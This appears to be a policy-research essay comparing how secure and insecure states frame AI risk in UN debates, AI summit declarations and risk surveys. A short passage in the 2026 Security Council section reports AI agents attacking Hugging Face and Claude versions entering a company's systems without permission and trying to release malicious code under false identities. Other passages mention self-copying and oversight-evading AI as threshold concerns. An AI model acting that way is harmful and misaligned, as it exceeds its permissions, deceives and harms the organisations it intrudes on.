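South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, convened an open debate on 24 September 2025 about how AI could help or harm peace. Near the start, Bengio told members that AI might surpass most people at most mental tasks within five to ten years, and that without guarantees of safety it could end up beyond anyone's control. Every government that spoke after him had heard this warning.

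Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, first asked for global standards on bias, privacy and the protection of vulnerable people, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate. He next asked for fair access to AI and warned of "digital colonialism", and then turned to autonomous weapons, disinformation and interference in peace talks. His army was fighting the jihadist group al-Shabaab at the time, so by Ayoob's test of whether a danger could bring down the state, autonomous weapons and interference in peace talks should have come first. The order only hints at his priorities, though, because speakers sometimes save their strongest point for last.

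Musa Timothy Kabba, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, gave a historical reason for African distrust. He called the subject "quite visceral" because ships had carried Africans into slavery and gunpowder had killed them (United Nations, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*). His position is close to the exposure view, because he expected Africa to suffer most from whatever went wrong. He wanted a global framework to restrain the few countries and companies that control AI, a worldwide survey of its military uses, and transfers of technology, but he did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly.

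Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, illustrated the AI divide by saying that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that internet coverage there is 38%, against more than 68% worldwide. He said Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for military AI. Algeria, Guyana, Sierra Leone and Somalia usually coordinated their positions on the Council that year, so their similar speeches are weaker evidence than four separate opinions would be.

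Panama has no army and is far richer than Somalia, but its foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, warned of similar harms, including disinformation in fragile countries, cyberattacks and extremists who recruit through video games. He went further than Mohamud on the companies that build large models, calling the lack of regulation a systemic risk and asking for independent audits. He did not mention AI escaping human control.

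In a speech at the UN, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said of AI governance, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He listed "so-called 'existential risks'" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations that endangered progress. The speech was a poor guide to which risks the administration took seriously at home. Two months earlier, it had directed federal agencies in its AI plan to test whether frontier models could help make biological weapons.

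Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said that AI must stay under human control and warned that terrorists and criminal networks could misuse it. He said at least as much about access, criticising "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American limits on technology exports, and promising developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, came closest to Bengio's view. He said that superintelligence was on the horizon and that AI could put new chemical and biological weapons within reach of "malign actors". He did not mention the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

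### Warnings of catastrophe from states without frontier AI

Guatemala, which was not a Council member but spoke when the debate resumed, made the most specific proposal about loss of control. Its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, suggested that the Council consider "red lines" against AI that improves itself, AI that copies itself without human help, and AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, according to a second United Nations transcript.

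Guatemala has widespread poverty, weak courts and no AI industry, so neither the crowding-out view nor the builder view would have predicted that it would raise a distant danger. It probably did not come up with the list itself. Scientists had circulated similar lists for more than a year, and Bengio told the Council that he and some 200 others had called for international red lines that week. If insecurity mainly uses up officials' time, a ready-made proposal would let a government like Guatemala's speak about such a danger.

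Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, agreed that AI was an existential threat as well as an opportunity. Russia's representative said that the AI race, like the arms race, could endanger humanity's future, and Belarus's foreign minister quoted his president's warning that self-teaching AI could doom humankind. Both governments were under Western sanctions, and their warnings were also complaints about the West's lead in the race. Russia's representative complained that Western states held too many Council seats, and Belarus's minister accused the West of lowering a silicon curtain between itself and everyone else.

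Other speakers raised catastrophic risks involving nuclear weapons. Kabba mentioned AI in nuclear command systems, and Pakistan's defence minister, who cited the recent fighting with India, asked for communication between states about AI and nuclear weapons. Nepal's delegate raised AI in nuclear systems, and Brazil's said that a software error could put millions of lives at risk, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate's last part. Diplomats have discussed nuclear war for decades, whereas loss of control over frontier AI was new to many of them. A government that did not take up Bengio's warning may still have been concerned about disasters on the same scale.

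Nepal's delegate spoke about two weeks after protesters brought down the country's government, but still covered nuclear escalation, cyberattacks, lost jobs and an AI arms race. The delegate also admitted that Nepal lacked infrastructure and skills and relied on foreign platforms. Diplomats in New York can evidently attend to distant dangers during a crisis at home.

Denmark is a useful comparison because it is rich and well run but has no frontier developer. Its delegate raised disinformation, cyberattacks and human control over weapons, nearly the same concerns that Somalia's president had named. Neither speaker mentioned loss of control over frontier AI. The two speeches differed mainly on access, which Denmark covered in one sentence and Somalia made one of its three priorities.

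### The Council turns to frontier AI in 2026

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says the reason was serious accidents that summer with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that agents attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July and that the company counted about 17,600 actions by them. In separate cases, versions of Anthropic's model Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. Barrot thought it naive to assume that governments knew about every incident.

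Bengio told ambassadors that the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke and made their own proposals.

Kratsios again represented the United States. Shang and Tan (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report, that he said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had attacked the idea of existential risk in 2025, but in the passages that reporters chose in 2026 he attacked the remedies, a pause and global rules. That same month the United States had agreed on a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, so it was willing to treat such dangers as real in a setting it could control.

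China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give equal weight to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts the American refusal with China's call for shared global governance. Britain's foreign secretary wanted transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents, and said AI's large benefits would be attainable only with regulation. Russia's deputy ambassador put human control first but said each state should decide its own controls.

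Shang and Tan's report covers only the five permanent members, including France. Among the insecure members, Pakistan's answer is the best documented, because its foreign ministry published the speech. But it cannot represent the views of Somalia, DR Congo, Liberia and Colombia, which also held seats. Liberia, for example, does not have Pakistan's nuclear weapons or its large, experienced diplomatic service.

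Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's deputy prime minister and foreign minister, said his government took seriously calls to pace frontier AI (slowing its development until safety work catches up). He added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026). He also spoke of misinformation and cyberattacks, warned against excluding countries from technology, and supported a Chinese-led initiative for cooperation on AI (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

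Dar was therefore open to a proposal intended to prevent catastrophe, on condition that it did not lock Pakistan out. His position acknowledges the danger without ranking it first. A government can also support pacing for its own reasons, since slower frontier development would give a country that is behind more time to catch up.

### The 2026 General Debate

Leaders choose their own subjects in the General Assembly's annual debate, so their remarks on AI there are closer to an unprompted view. AI came up in 128 statements, for very different reasons. Jahangir and Hendrix selected a line or two from each of several governments outside the West and China. These excerpts show each government's emphasis but not everything it said.

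Nigeria's speech was the most defiant. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its promise for health care, education, farming and public administration. The speech widens the gap that Iluobe and Selvan found between Nigeria's strategy and its public statements. Although Nigeria has several armed conflicts, Tinubu's government seems to have treated missing out on AI as a larger danger than its use in war.

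DR Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, said that the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, said almost the same thing and asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. Poverty seems a better explanation for the similar wording than war, because both countries are poor but only DR Congo was at war, in its east.

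Suminwa also backed a proposed fund for capacity-building, meaning money, training and computing power for countries that lack them, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, connected Africa's minerals to its claim to a role in writing the rules. Both ministers presented minerals as a source of influence, whereas in the builder view such countries have little influence over AI. In the quoted passages, they used that influence to seek industry and a say in the rules, and neither tied it to the safety of frontier models.

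Barbados was meant to test whether a calm country with no AI industry and few specialists would raise loss of control unprompted. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that every state should have the chance to shape the rules because AI would affect them all. This is a demand for a voice, as the builder view predicts. However, Barbados also agreed to host the Scientific Panel's second in-person meeting in November 2026, which takes more effort than making a statement in a speech.

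Other governments were divided in ways that have little to do with insecurity:

- Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI.
- Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents.
- India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to build its own models and set its own policy.
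- South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which everyone would share in AI-based health care, social security and other services.

Lee had put more emphasis on AI's dangers at the Security Council a year earlier, when he compared AI to a tiger cub that might devour its keepers and warned of terrorism and cyberattacks if it escaped human control. That 2025 speech fits what both the builder view and the crowding-out view predict for South Korea, while the 2026 proposal is mostly about sharing AI's benefits.

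### The Global Dialogue and the vote on the Scientific Panel

The first Global Dialogue ended in Geneva two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called there for harmonised global rules, asked governments to put child safety first and criticised the concentration of AI power in a few countries and companies, according to Pakistan Today's *UN chief calls for global AI rules* (2026). The co-chairs then published a non-binding summary. It records continuing differences over priorities, which supports the premise that governments rank AI risks differently, but it does not list which risks each government ranks first.

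In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members by a recorded vote of 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. China, Russia, many American allies and many developing countries voted in favour.

The two main frontier states took opposite sides on a body that studies AI risk, so having a frontier industry did not decide the vote. Being at war did not explain much either. Ukraine was the clearest case of a country at war that withheld support, but the list of members included a Russian expert, which is reason enough for Ukraine to abstain, whatever its view of AI. Another 72 states did not vote. Some may have had no diplomat available, and others may not have wanted to offend the United States.

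### The statements by group

The table sorts the main speeches into the four groups. Some placements are debatable. Sierra Leone and Bangladesh count as insecure mainly because they are poor, while Algeria is calm at home but borders Mali and Libya. A dash means the speech, or the part reporters quoted, did not address the subject. For the 2026 speeches, some dashes may only reflect which lines reporters chose to quote.

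| Group | State and year | Near-term harm | Catastrophic risk | Access | Rules wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no leading AI industry | Somalia, 2025 | Bias, disinformation, autonomous weapons | – | Fair access, no "digital colonialism" | Global standards, monitoring of threats |
| | Sierra Leone, 2025 | Disinformation, bias, autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command, power of a few states and companies | Technology transfer, skills | UN-led governance, limits on military AI |
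| | Pakistan, 2026 | Misinformation, cyberattacks | Takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously | No gatekeeping | Human control, Chinese-led cooperation |
| | Nigeria, 2026 | Use of AI in war | Rejects "paranoia" | AI for health, schools and farming | – |
| | DR Congo, 2026 | – | – | No "intelligence divide", a capacity-building fund | Support for the Global Dialogue |
| | Bangladesh, 2026 | – | – | Technology transfer, affordable access | – |
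| Calmer, no leading AI industry | Algeria, 2025 | Cyberattacks, AI in the hands of armed groups | – | Equal access | Human decisions on lethal force |
| | Panama, 2025 | Disinformation, extremist recruitment | Calls the lack of regulation a systemic risk | Equal access | International framework, independent audits |
| | Guatemala, 2025 | Military escalation | Self-improving and self-copying AI, weapons of mass destruction | – | Red lines, binding limits on autonomous weapons |
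| | Barbados, 2026 | – | – | – | Rules that every state can shape |
| Threatened, with a leading AI industry | South Korea, 2025 and 2026 | Disinformation, cyberattacks | AI escaping human control | AI services for everyone | Common global norms |
| Frontier states | United States, 2025 and 2026 | Use of AI for political control | Dismissed in 2025 | Exports of American AI | No global governance |
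| | China, 2025 and 2026 | Misuse by criminals and extremists | AI must stay under human control | Training, no technology barriers | Central role for the UN |
| | United Kingdom (partial), 2025 and 2026 | Disinformation | Superintelligence, chemical and biological weapons | – | Safety rules, company transparency |

In their speeches, five of the six insecure states describe access as something they lack or fear losing, and Nigeria implies the same. The catastrophic-risk column has entries for countries in all four groups and is no fuller for calm states than for insecure ones.

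### Whether the 2026 incidents changed what insecure states say

The UN's leadership changed its emphasis. In September 2025 Guterres gave the Council four priorities: human control over the use of force, global regulation, truthful information in wartime, and closing the gap in AI capacity. A year later, days before the General Assembly opened, he named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

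Pakistan's position also changed. In 2025 its defence minister discussed military AI and capacity-building, and warned against monopolies over the technology. At the Geneva dialogue, just before the Hugging Face attack, a Pakistani delegate complained that a small group wrote the safety standards. In September 2026 Dar repeated that complaint and also supported the idea of pacing frontier AI development. But he was answering a different question, since France had asked the Council about frontier AI, whereas South Korea had asked in 2025 about peace and security in general. Some AI companies had also begun to call for a slower pace, which made the position easier for a foreign minister to take.

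At another Council meeting in November, Pakistan asked for guardrails against an AI arms race and for people to keep control of nuclear decisions (Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026)). Its interest in frontier risk may last only while others keep the subject on the agenda.

The passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote show no comparable shift by Nigeria, DR Congo or Bangladesh. All three spoke after the breach, two of them the day after the Council met to discuss it. Kenya and South Africa did sign the appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, but three days later Lamola used his speech to ask for an African share in rule-making. A government may sign a text on catastrophe and still use its few minutes at the podium for something it needs more.

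The agents attacked a Franco-American company and an Australian health database, and this choice of victims may have limited the effect. No poor or war-torn country is known to have suffered a similar intrusion, although such a country would be less likely to notice one. Costa Rica's experience suggests that governments attend much more to an attack on their own systems than to a report of an attack on someone else's.

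### How well the speeches fit each explanation

The view that insecurity crowds out attention to distant risks correctly predicts that Somalia, DR Congo and Bangladesh would say little about loss of control over AI. It also predicts that calm countries would raise the risk of catastrophe, but in 2025 only some did. Slovenia raised it, as did Guatemala despite its poverty. Denmark did not, and Panama made only a general remark about systemic risk. Nepal, whose government had just fallen, covered more kinds of disaster than either Denmark or Panama. Insecurity may still determine which subjects a president chooses, but it does not keep a delegation from discussing distant dangers.

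The builder view fits countries without an AI industry better than it fits the frontier states. Most countries without an AI industry, whether at war or at peace, asked for access, a voice in the rules, or both. If the view is right, the frontier states should be the most alarmed. Britain was alarmed, but China mentioned human control among other aims, and the United States ridiculed the whole subject in 2025. Building frontier AI gives a government people who understand the danger, but it also gives it companies to protect from foreign rules. In a public debate about global governance, the wish to protect those companies can hide concern about the danger, which is why American policy documents and speeches take different positions.

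Sierra Leone and Nepal argued, as the exposure view describes, that weaker countries would suffer more. Both concluded that they needed more capacity and fairer rules. Feeling exposed made them want AI more, and they named foreign domination as the threat at least as often as AI itself.

None of the three explanations accounts for diplomatic loyalty. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the Panel, and Argentina's President Milei, an ally of President Trump, spoke about regulation much as Kratsios did. Pakistan and Belarus, both close to Beijing, supported China's plan for a new AI cooperation body. Argentina has suffered repeated debt crises and Pakistan fights insurgents at home, so under the crowding-out view the two should have taken similar positions. But they took opposite positions on international rules for AI, each matching its larger partner's.

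## How the AI summit declarations changed, and who changed them

The AI summits are better evidence than UN speeches of which governments influence others, because many of the same governments signed successive declarations. They warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but the text they endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "harm" or "frontier".

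One possible reason the declarations changed is that later summits brought in poorer and less secure countries with other priorities. Another is that the frontier states and the hosts came to favor investment and national advantage.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the 28 countries and the European Union that agreed to it. They included Nigeria and Ukraine, which had wars on their own territory, and Israel, which Hamas had attacked less than a month earlier.

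These governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse of the most capable models or failures to control them, and worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also said that addressing bias, privacy and deceptive content was critically important, and welcomed efforts to help developing countries build AI capacity, so near-term harm and access were on the agenda from the start. The governments promised to support a research network on frontier AI safety but set no rules for developers.

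The next day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies went further and backed cooperation on testing models, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). All ten countries were rich, and they did not include China, Nigeria or Ukraine.

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-chaired the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) collects the summit's texts. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the main declaration, which gave equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity.

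Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a statement with the most specific language on catastrophe in the series. They said a model would pose a severe risk if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to propose thresholds for such risks before the next summit.

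The ministers' statement gave the strongest warning, and at least three states at war (Nigeria, Ukraine and Israel) signed it, as did Kenya and Rwanda. China, one of the two main frontier states, is not on the list of signatories, and neither are Brazil and Ireland, though all three had been at Bletchley Park.

### Paris and New Delhi

France and India co-chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. People from more than 100 countries took part, according to the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the Élysée, the French president's office. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported that 61 countries, including China, backed the statement. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to back it.

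The Paris statement contains no thresholds and no warning of catastrophe. On safety, the signatories praised the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on AI's risks to "information integrity". They put access first among their six priorities and also wanted to avoid market concentration. The statement covers only civilian uses of AI, since governments discuss military AI at separate summits.

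The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of the summit's declaration: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Pakistan did not endorse it, probably because it had fought India nine months earlier.

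The New Delhi text comes closest to a warning when it says that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important". At Bletchley Park, governments had called a better understanding of the risks "especially urgent". The table compares the four texts on other subjects.

| Text | Near-term harm | Access | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bias, privacy, deceptive content | Help for developing countries to build capacity | A research network on frontier AI safety, national policies based on risk |
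| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Privacy, weak data protection | Training and joint research with developing countries | Proposals on thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, 2025 | False information, effects on work | First priority, with a new platform for public-interest AI | Observatories on jobs and energy, support for the UN panel and dialogue |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None named, though it covers skills and energy demand | Main subject, with a charter on spreading AI | Voluntary platforms, guidelines and handbooks |

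The New Delhi declaration promises little even on access, its main subject. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders' Declaration Means* points out that the declaration makes no concrete commitments on open-source AI.

### Whether newcomers changed the agenda

The timing alone can't show whether the declarations changed because more countries signed or because the hosts changed. Language on catastrophe was most specific in Seoul, where attendance had hardly changed. It disappeared in Paris, when the number of signatories doubled and new hosts took over.

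Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. Ukraine, Kenya and Rwanda signed at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in New Delhi, so they endorsed a warning of catastrophe in 2023 and a text that left it out in 2026. If the 26 countries that endorsed both texts had wanted to keep the warning, they could have issued a separate statement, as ten countries did at each of the first two summits.

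The newcomers were also less insecure than the wider attendance suggests. Of the 64 countries on the New Delhi list that were not at Bletchley Park, 28 are European, including Norway and Finland, which launched an appeal to control frontier AI seven months later. Four of the 90 countries in New Delhi (Ethiopia, Mozambique, Myanmar and Ukraine) are on the World Bank's current conflict list, or 4%, compared with two of the 28 at Bletchley Park, or 7%. Countries the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income made up roughly a fifth of the signatories both times. Somalia, DR Congo and Yemen signed neither text.

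None of this shows that insecure governments cared about catastrophe in 2023. They gave up nothing by signing, and officials short of time may have accepted whatever the host proposed. But the signatures make it hard to blame those governments for the change. The accounts of the negotiations name India, France and the EU, and none traces a new priority to a country at war.

### What the hosts wanted

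India, a developing country, helped change the agenda, but as a host. It attended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, where others drafted the declarations. Jacob (2025) reports in *India seeks inclusive AI for Global South* that India joined all five preparatory working groups for the Paris summit and wanted global governance to take account of the global South. Singh and Verdier, the Indian and French co-chairs of the governance group, report in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group brought together 29 states, seven technology companies and others for seven months.

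Nidhi Singh (2026), of the think tank Carnegie India, welcomed the result of the New Delhi summit. In her view, it established that spreading AI and achieving development are legitimate aims for cooperation in their own right, and that governments need not deal with safety first.

India is poor enough that economic hardship may have influenced its priorities, as the crowding-out view would suggest, but it also had large commercial aims. During the summit, the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion for AI infrastructure and energy, according to *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by the consultancy DGA Group. India also signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative on supply chains for AI.

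The declaration India wrote names no present dangers, although they should fill it if hardship had simply turned India's attention to them. India does take these dangers seriously at home. On 10 February it announced that online platforms must remove reported deepfakes within three hours. It seems to have left harm out of the declaration for the sake of agreement and investment. Its government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

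France had similar motives at the Paris summit. Just before it opened, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France.

### What the frontier states refused and signed

The removal of catastrophe language from the Paris statement probably began with the French and Indian hosts. The United States and the United Kingdom did not cause it by refusing to sign. The Council of the European Union (2025) sent its members the text on 7 February, four days before the refusals became public, and that version already mentioned safety only in praising earlier summits. The preparatory group must have started in about July 2024, when the Biden administration, which had signed at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, was still in office.

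The British prime minister's office said it could not agree with every part of the Paris statement and would sign only what served the national interest, according to The Wire. A government spokesperson also complained that the statement did not deal properly with national security. Three days after the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Britain's refusal to sign is poor evidence that it had stopped worrying about severe risks, though it had changed how it described them.

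The United States refused to sign for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. An unnamed official told the Financial Times that the language on international cooperation had deterred the United States.

The Paris signatories had backed the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. A year later, the New Delhi text mentioned neither and promised to respect national sovereignty. It also left out "inclusivity", a central theme of the Indian prime minister's speech. DGA Group reports that a planned "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during the negotiations. It says outside pressure appears to have softened parts of the text, but does not say who applied it.

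The United States signed the declaration, but Kratsios, who led its delegation, opposed any international mandate to govern AI. He defined sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" and announced a $200 million package for AI in the Indo-Pacific and a World Bank fund to help countries adopt AI. In a separate declaration, the United States and India committed to an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting formal global governance. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the news agency AFP that the wide endorsement was a sign of an "AI-industry approved" agenda.

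China's record is harder to interpret. It signed the declarations at Bletchley Park, Paris and New Delhi, but not the Seoul ministers' statement. Few Chinese delegates came to New Delhi, partly because the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*. Beijing may have disliked the Seoul statement's language on severe risk, or a process led by the United States and its allies.

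The evidence supports the second explanation better than the first. Insecure countries mostly joined texts that others had written. The hosts' ambitions explain most of the change in Paris, and India's wish for American support probably explains some of the change in New Delhi.

### Safety at the edge of the New Delhi summit

According to DGA Group, engineered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events in New Delhi but hardly at all in the main public sessions. On 20 February, the non-governmental organisation AI Safety Connect and its partners ran one of those side events, on coordinating AI safety. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains the transcript.

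Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, began with online fraud, deepfakes and harm to children and older people. He then argued that rules without an agency to enforce them would be "just strong on paper", and that countries needed experts to prepare for the risks of the next generation of technology. Malaysia had already acted on this in 2025, when it chaired ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, and set up a regional AI safety network.

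Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states rely on technology from elsewhere and often can't set the rules, but can work out which safety policies succeed. She compared this with deciding how long aircraft must wait to take off behind an Airbus A380. The safe gap depends on research, tests and simulations, and airlines suffer if every country chooses a different one.

Sangbu Kim, a vice president of the World Bank, said that AI was a powerful tool for both attack and defense, and that countries with little capacity can't foresee new kinds of attack. He wanted them to learn from technology companies that use AI to attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

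The session is evidence against the idea that developing countries care only about growth, but it is weaker evidence about insecure countries. Singapore is among the world's richest countries, Malaysia is at peace, and no minister from a country at war sat on the panel. The organisers also chose the subject. The two speakers who wanted AI developers to slow down came from elsewhere. Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, favoured occasional pauses for testing, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor, feared a race to superintelligence.

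Another New Delhi event launched a Global South AI Safety Research Network. Its first projects include tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, and guidelines for governments that buy AI, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*. Urvashi Aneja, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said that the countries with the most to gain from AI are the most excluded from its safety governance. These are researchers' priorities, and they mostly concern near-term harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI took up some of them in New Delhi, making voluntary commitments that include safety testing in more languages.

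### The drafts that would settle the question

The EU opened its talks on the New Delhi declaration in mid-January 2026. The revised draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, matches the final text almost word for word and already includes the "Trusted AI Commons". Anyone who softened the declaration had therefore done so by 10 February, and the later delay added signatories without changing the substance.

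India's first draft and the delegations' written comments on it are missing. If Ethiopia or Mozambique had asked India to replace warnings with promises of access, the attendance explanation would regain support. If the request to drop "safety" came from Washington, or if India's first draft had no warnings to soften, the frontier states and hosts would be responsible.

Researchers would need the Bletchley Park drafts to see whether Nigeria, Kenya or India asked for the passages on capacity-building, and whether any of them resisted the word "catastrophic". For Seoul, a record of the ministers' talks might explain why China did not sign. For Paris, researchers would need the working groups' papers from 2024, above all any draft that still contained the thresholds promised in Seoul.

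Some of these papers may be obtainable. EU law lets citizens request documents from the Council, except those whose release would damage international relations. India's transparency law has a similar exception, and a ministry could easily apply it to other governments' comments. A delegation can also publish its own proposals, which would be the simplest way for an insecure state to show that it asked for something different.

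## What surveys show about fear of AI in insecure countries

Researchers may wait years for a ministry's negotiating papers, but they can already survey business leaders, experts and ordinary citizens about their fears. If immediate threats make the public, as well as cabinets, worry less about distant ones, respondents in countries at war should rank AI low among the threats they face. If the builder view is right, worry should be highest in countries where companies make AI.

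### Where AI ranks among other threats

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* has the widest comparison between countries. Between March and June 2025, the Forum asked more than 11,000 business executives in 116 economies to pick, from a list of 34 risks, the five they thought would threaten their own country most over the following two years. In 20 economies, "adverse outcomes of artificial intelligence technologies" was among the five risks that executives chose most often.

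The table gives results for countries in each of the four groups. The Forum published none for Somalia, Barbados, Israel or mainland China.

| Group | Country | First-ranked threat | Place of AI | Related risks in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no leading AI industry | Ukraine | Armed conflict | Outside top five | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons (5th) |
| | Yemen | Inflation | Outside top five | – |
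| | DR Congo | Lack of jobs | Outside top five | – |
| | Nigeria | Lack of jobs | Outside top five | – |
| | Pakistan | Lack of jobs | Outside top five | Misinformation (3rd) |
| Calmer, no leading AI industry | Norway | Declining health | Outside top five | Misinformation (4th) |
| | Zambia | Lack of jobs | Outside top five | Misinformation (5th) |
| | Ghana | Lack of jobs | 2nd | – |
| Threatened, with a leading AI industry | South Korea | Economic downturn | 5th | – |
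| Frontier states | United States | Economic downturn | 4th | Misinformation (3rd) |
| | United Kingdom (partial) | Economic downturn | Outside top five | Misinformation (3rd) |

The survey covered eight countries on the World Bank's conflict list: Cameroon, DR Congo, Iraq, Mali, Mozambique, Nigeria, Ukraine and Yemen. None has AI among its top five risks, as the crowding-out view predicts. But AI was outside the top five in 96 of the 116 economies surveyed, so eight economies picked at random would all leave it out about one time in five.

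Hardship alone does not seem to keep AI off the list of top risks. Executives in Nigeria, DR Congo and Pakistan ranked lack of jobs first and weak public services second. Executives in Kenya, Indonesia and the Philippines gave the same top two risks but ranked AI fifth, third and fourth, respectively. Some of them may fear AI because it could take jobs.

The results for the United States and South Korea fit the builder view, but most of the 20 economies have no company that builds frontier AI. Executives in Germany, Kuwait and Viet Nam ranked AI first, while those in the United Kingdom left it out of their top five.

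The national samples are also small, averaging about 95 executives, and executives are better off than most people in their countries. In Mali, where the army has fought jihadist groups since 2012, executives ranked cyber insecurity first and biodiversity loss second, and armed conflict did not make the top five. They may have been wary of criticising a military government, or the sample may have been unusual, so a single country's list is weak evidence.

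The two-year limit matters even more, because an executive who expected an AI catastrophe in 2032 had no reason to choose AI. In a separate Forum survey, about 1,300 experts rated how severe 33 risks would be over two years and over ten. AI came 30th for the shorter period and fifth for the longer one, the largest rise of any risk. The ten-year question would suit a comparison of insecure and secure countries much better, but only 5.6% of those experts, about 73 people, lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

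### Which harms people have in mind

Executives who chose AI did not say what they feared from it. The Forum listed misinformation, cyber insecurity, surveillance and concentration of technology as separate risks, so an executive worried about faked election videos could choose misinformation instead of AI. Misinformation made the top five in 24 economies, slightly more than AI did. Most of these economies were fairly secure, including Norway, the Netherlands and Canada. Of the eight conflict countries, only Mozambique had misinformation in its top five, tied for fifth.

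The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) covers the general public in fewer countries. In November 2025 the consultancy Kekst CNC polled 11,099 adults in the G7 countries, Brazil, China, India and South Africa for the Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. Respondents judged how great each of 32 risks to their country was overall, how much damage it would do, how soon it might arrive, whether it was growing, and how well prepared the country was. Kekst CNC averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

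The index has one item on AI, "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". Between 2021 and 2025 it rose 12 places in the G7 ranking and five in the other four countries' ranking. Some of that rise came from other risks falling. In the G7, for example, the risk of a future pandemic dropped 18 places as Covid-19 receded.

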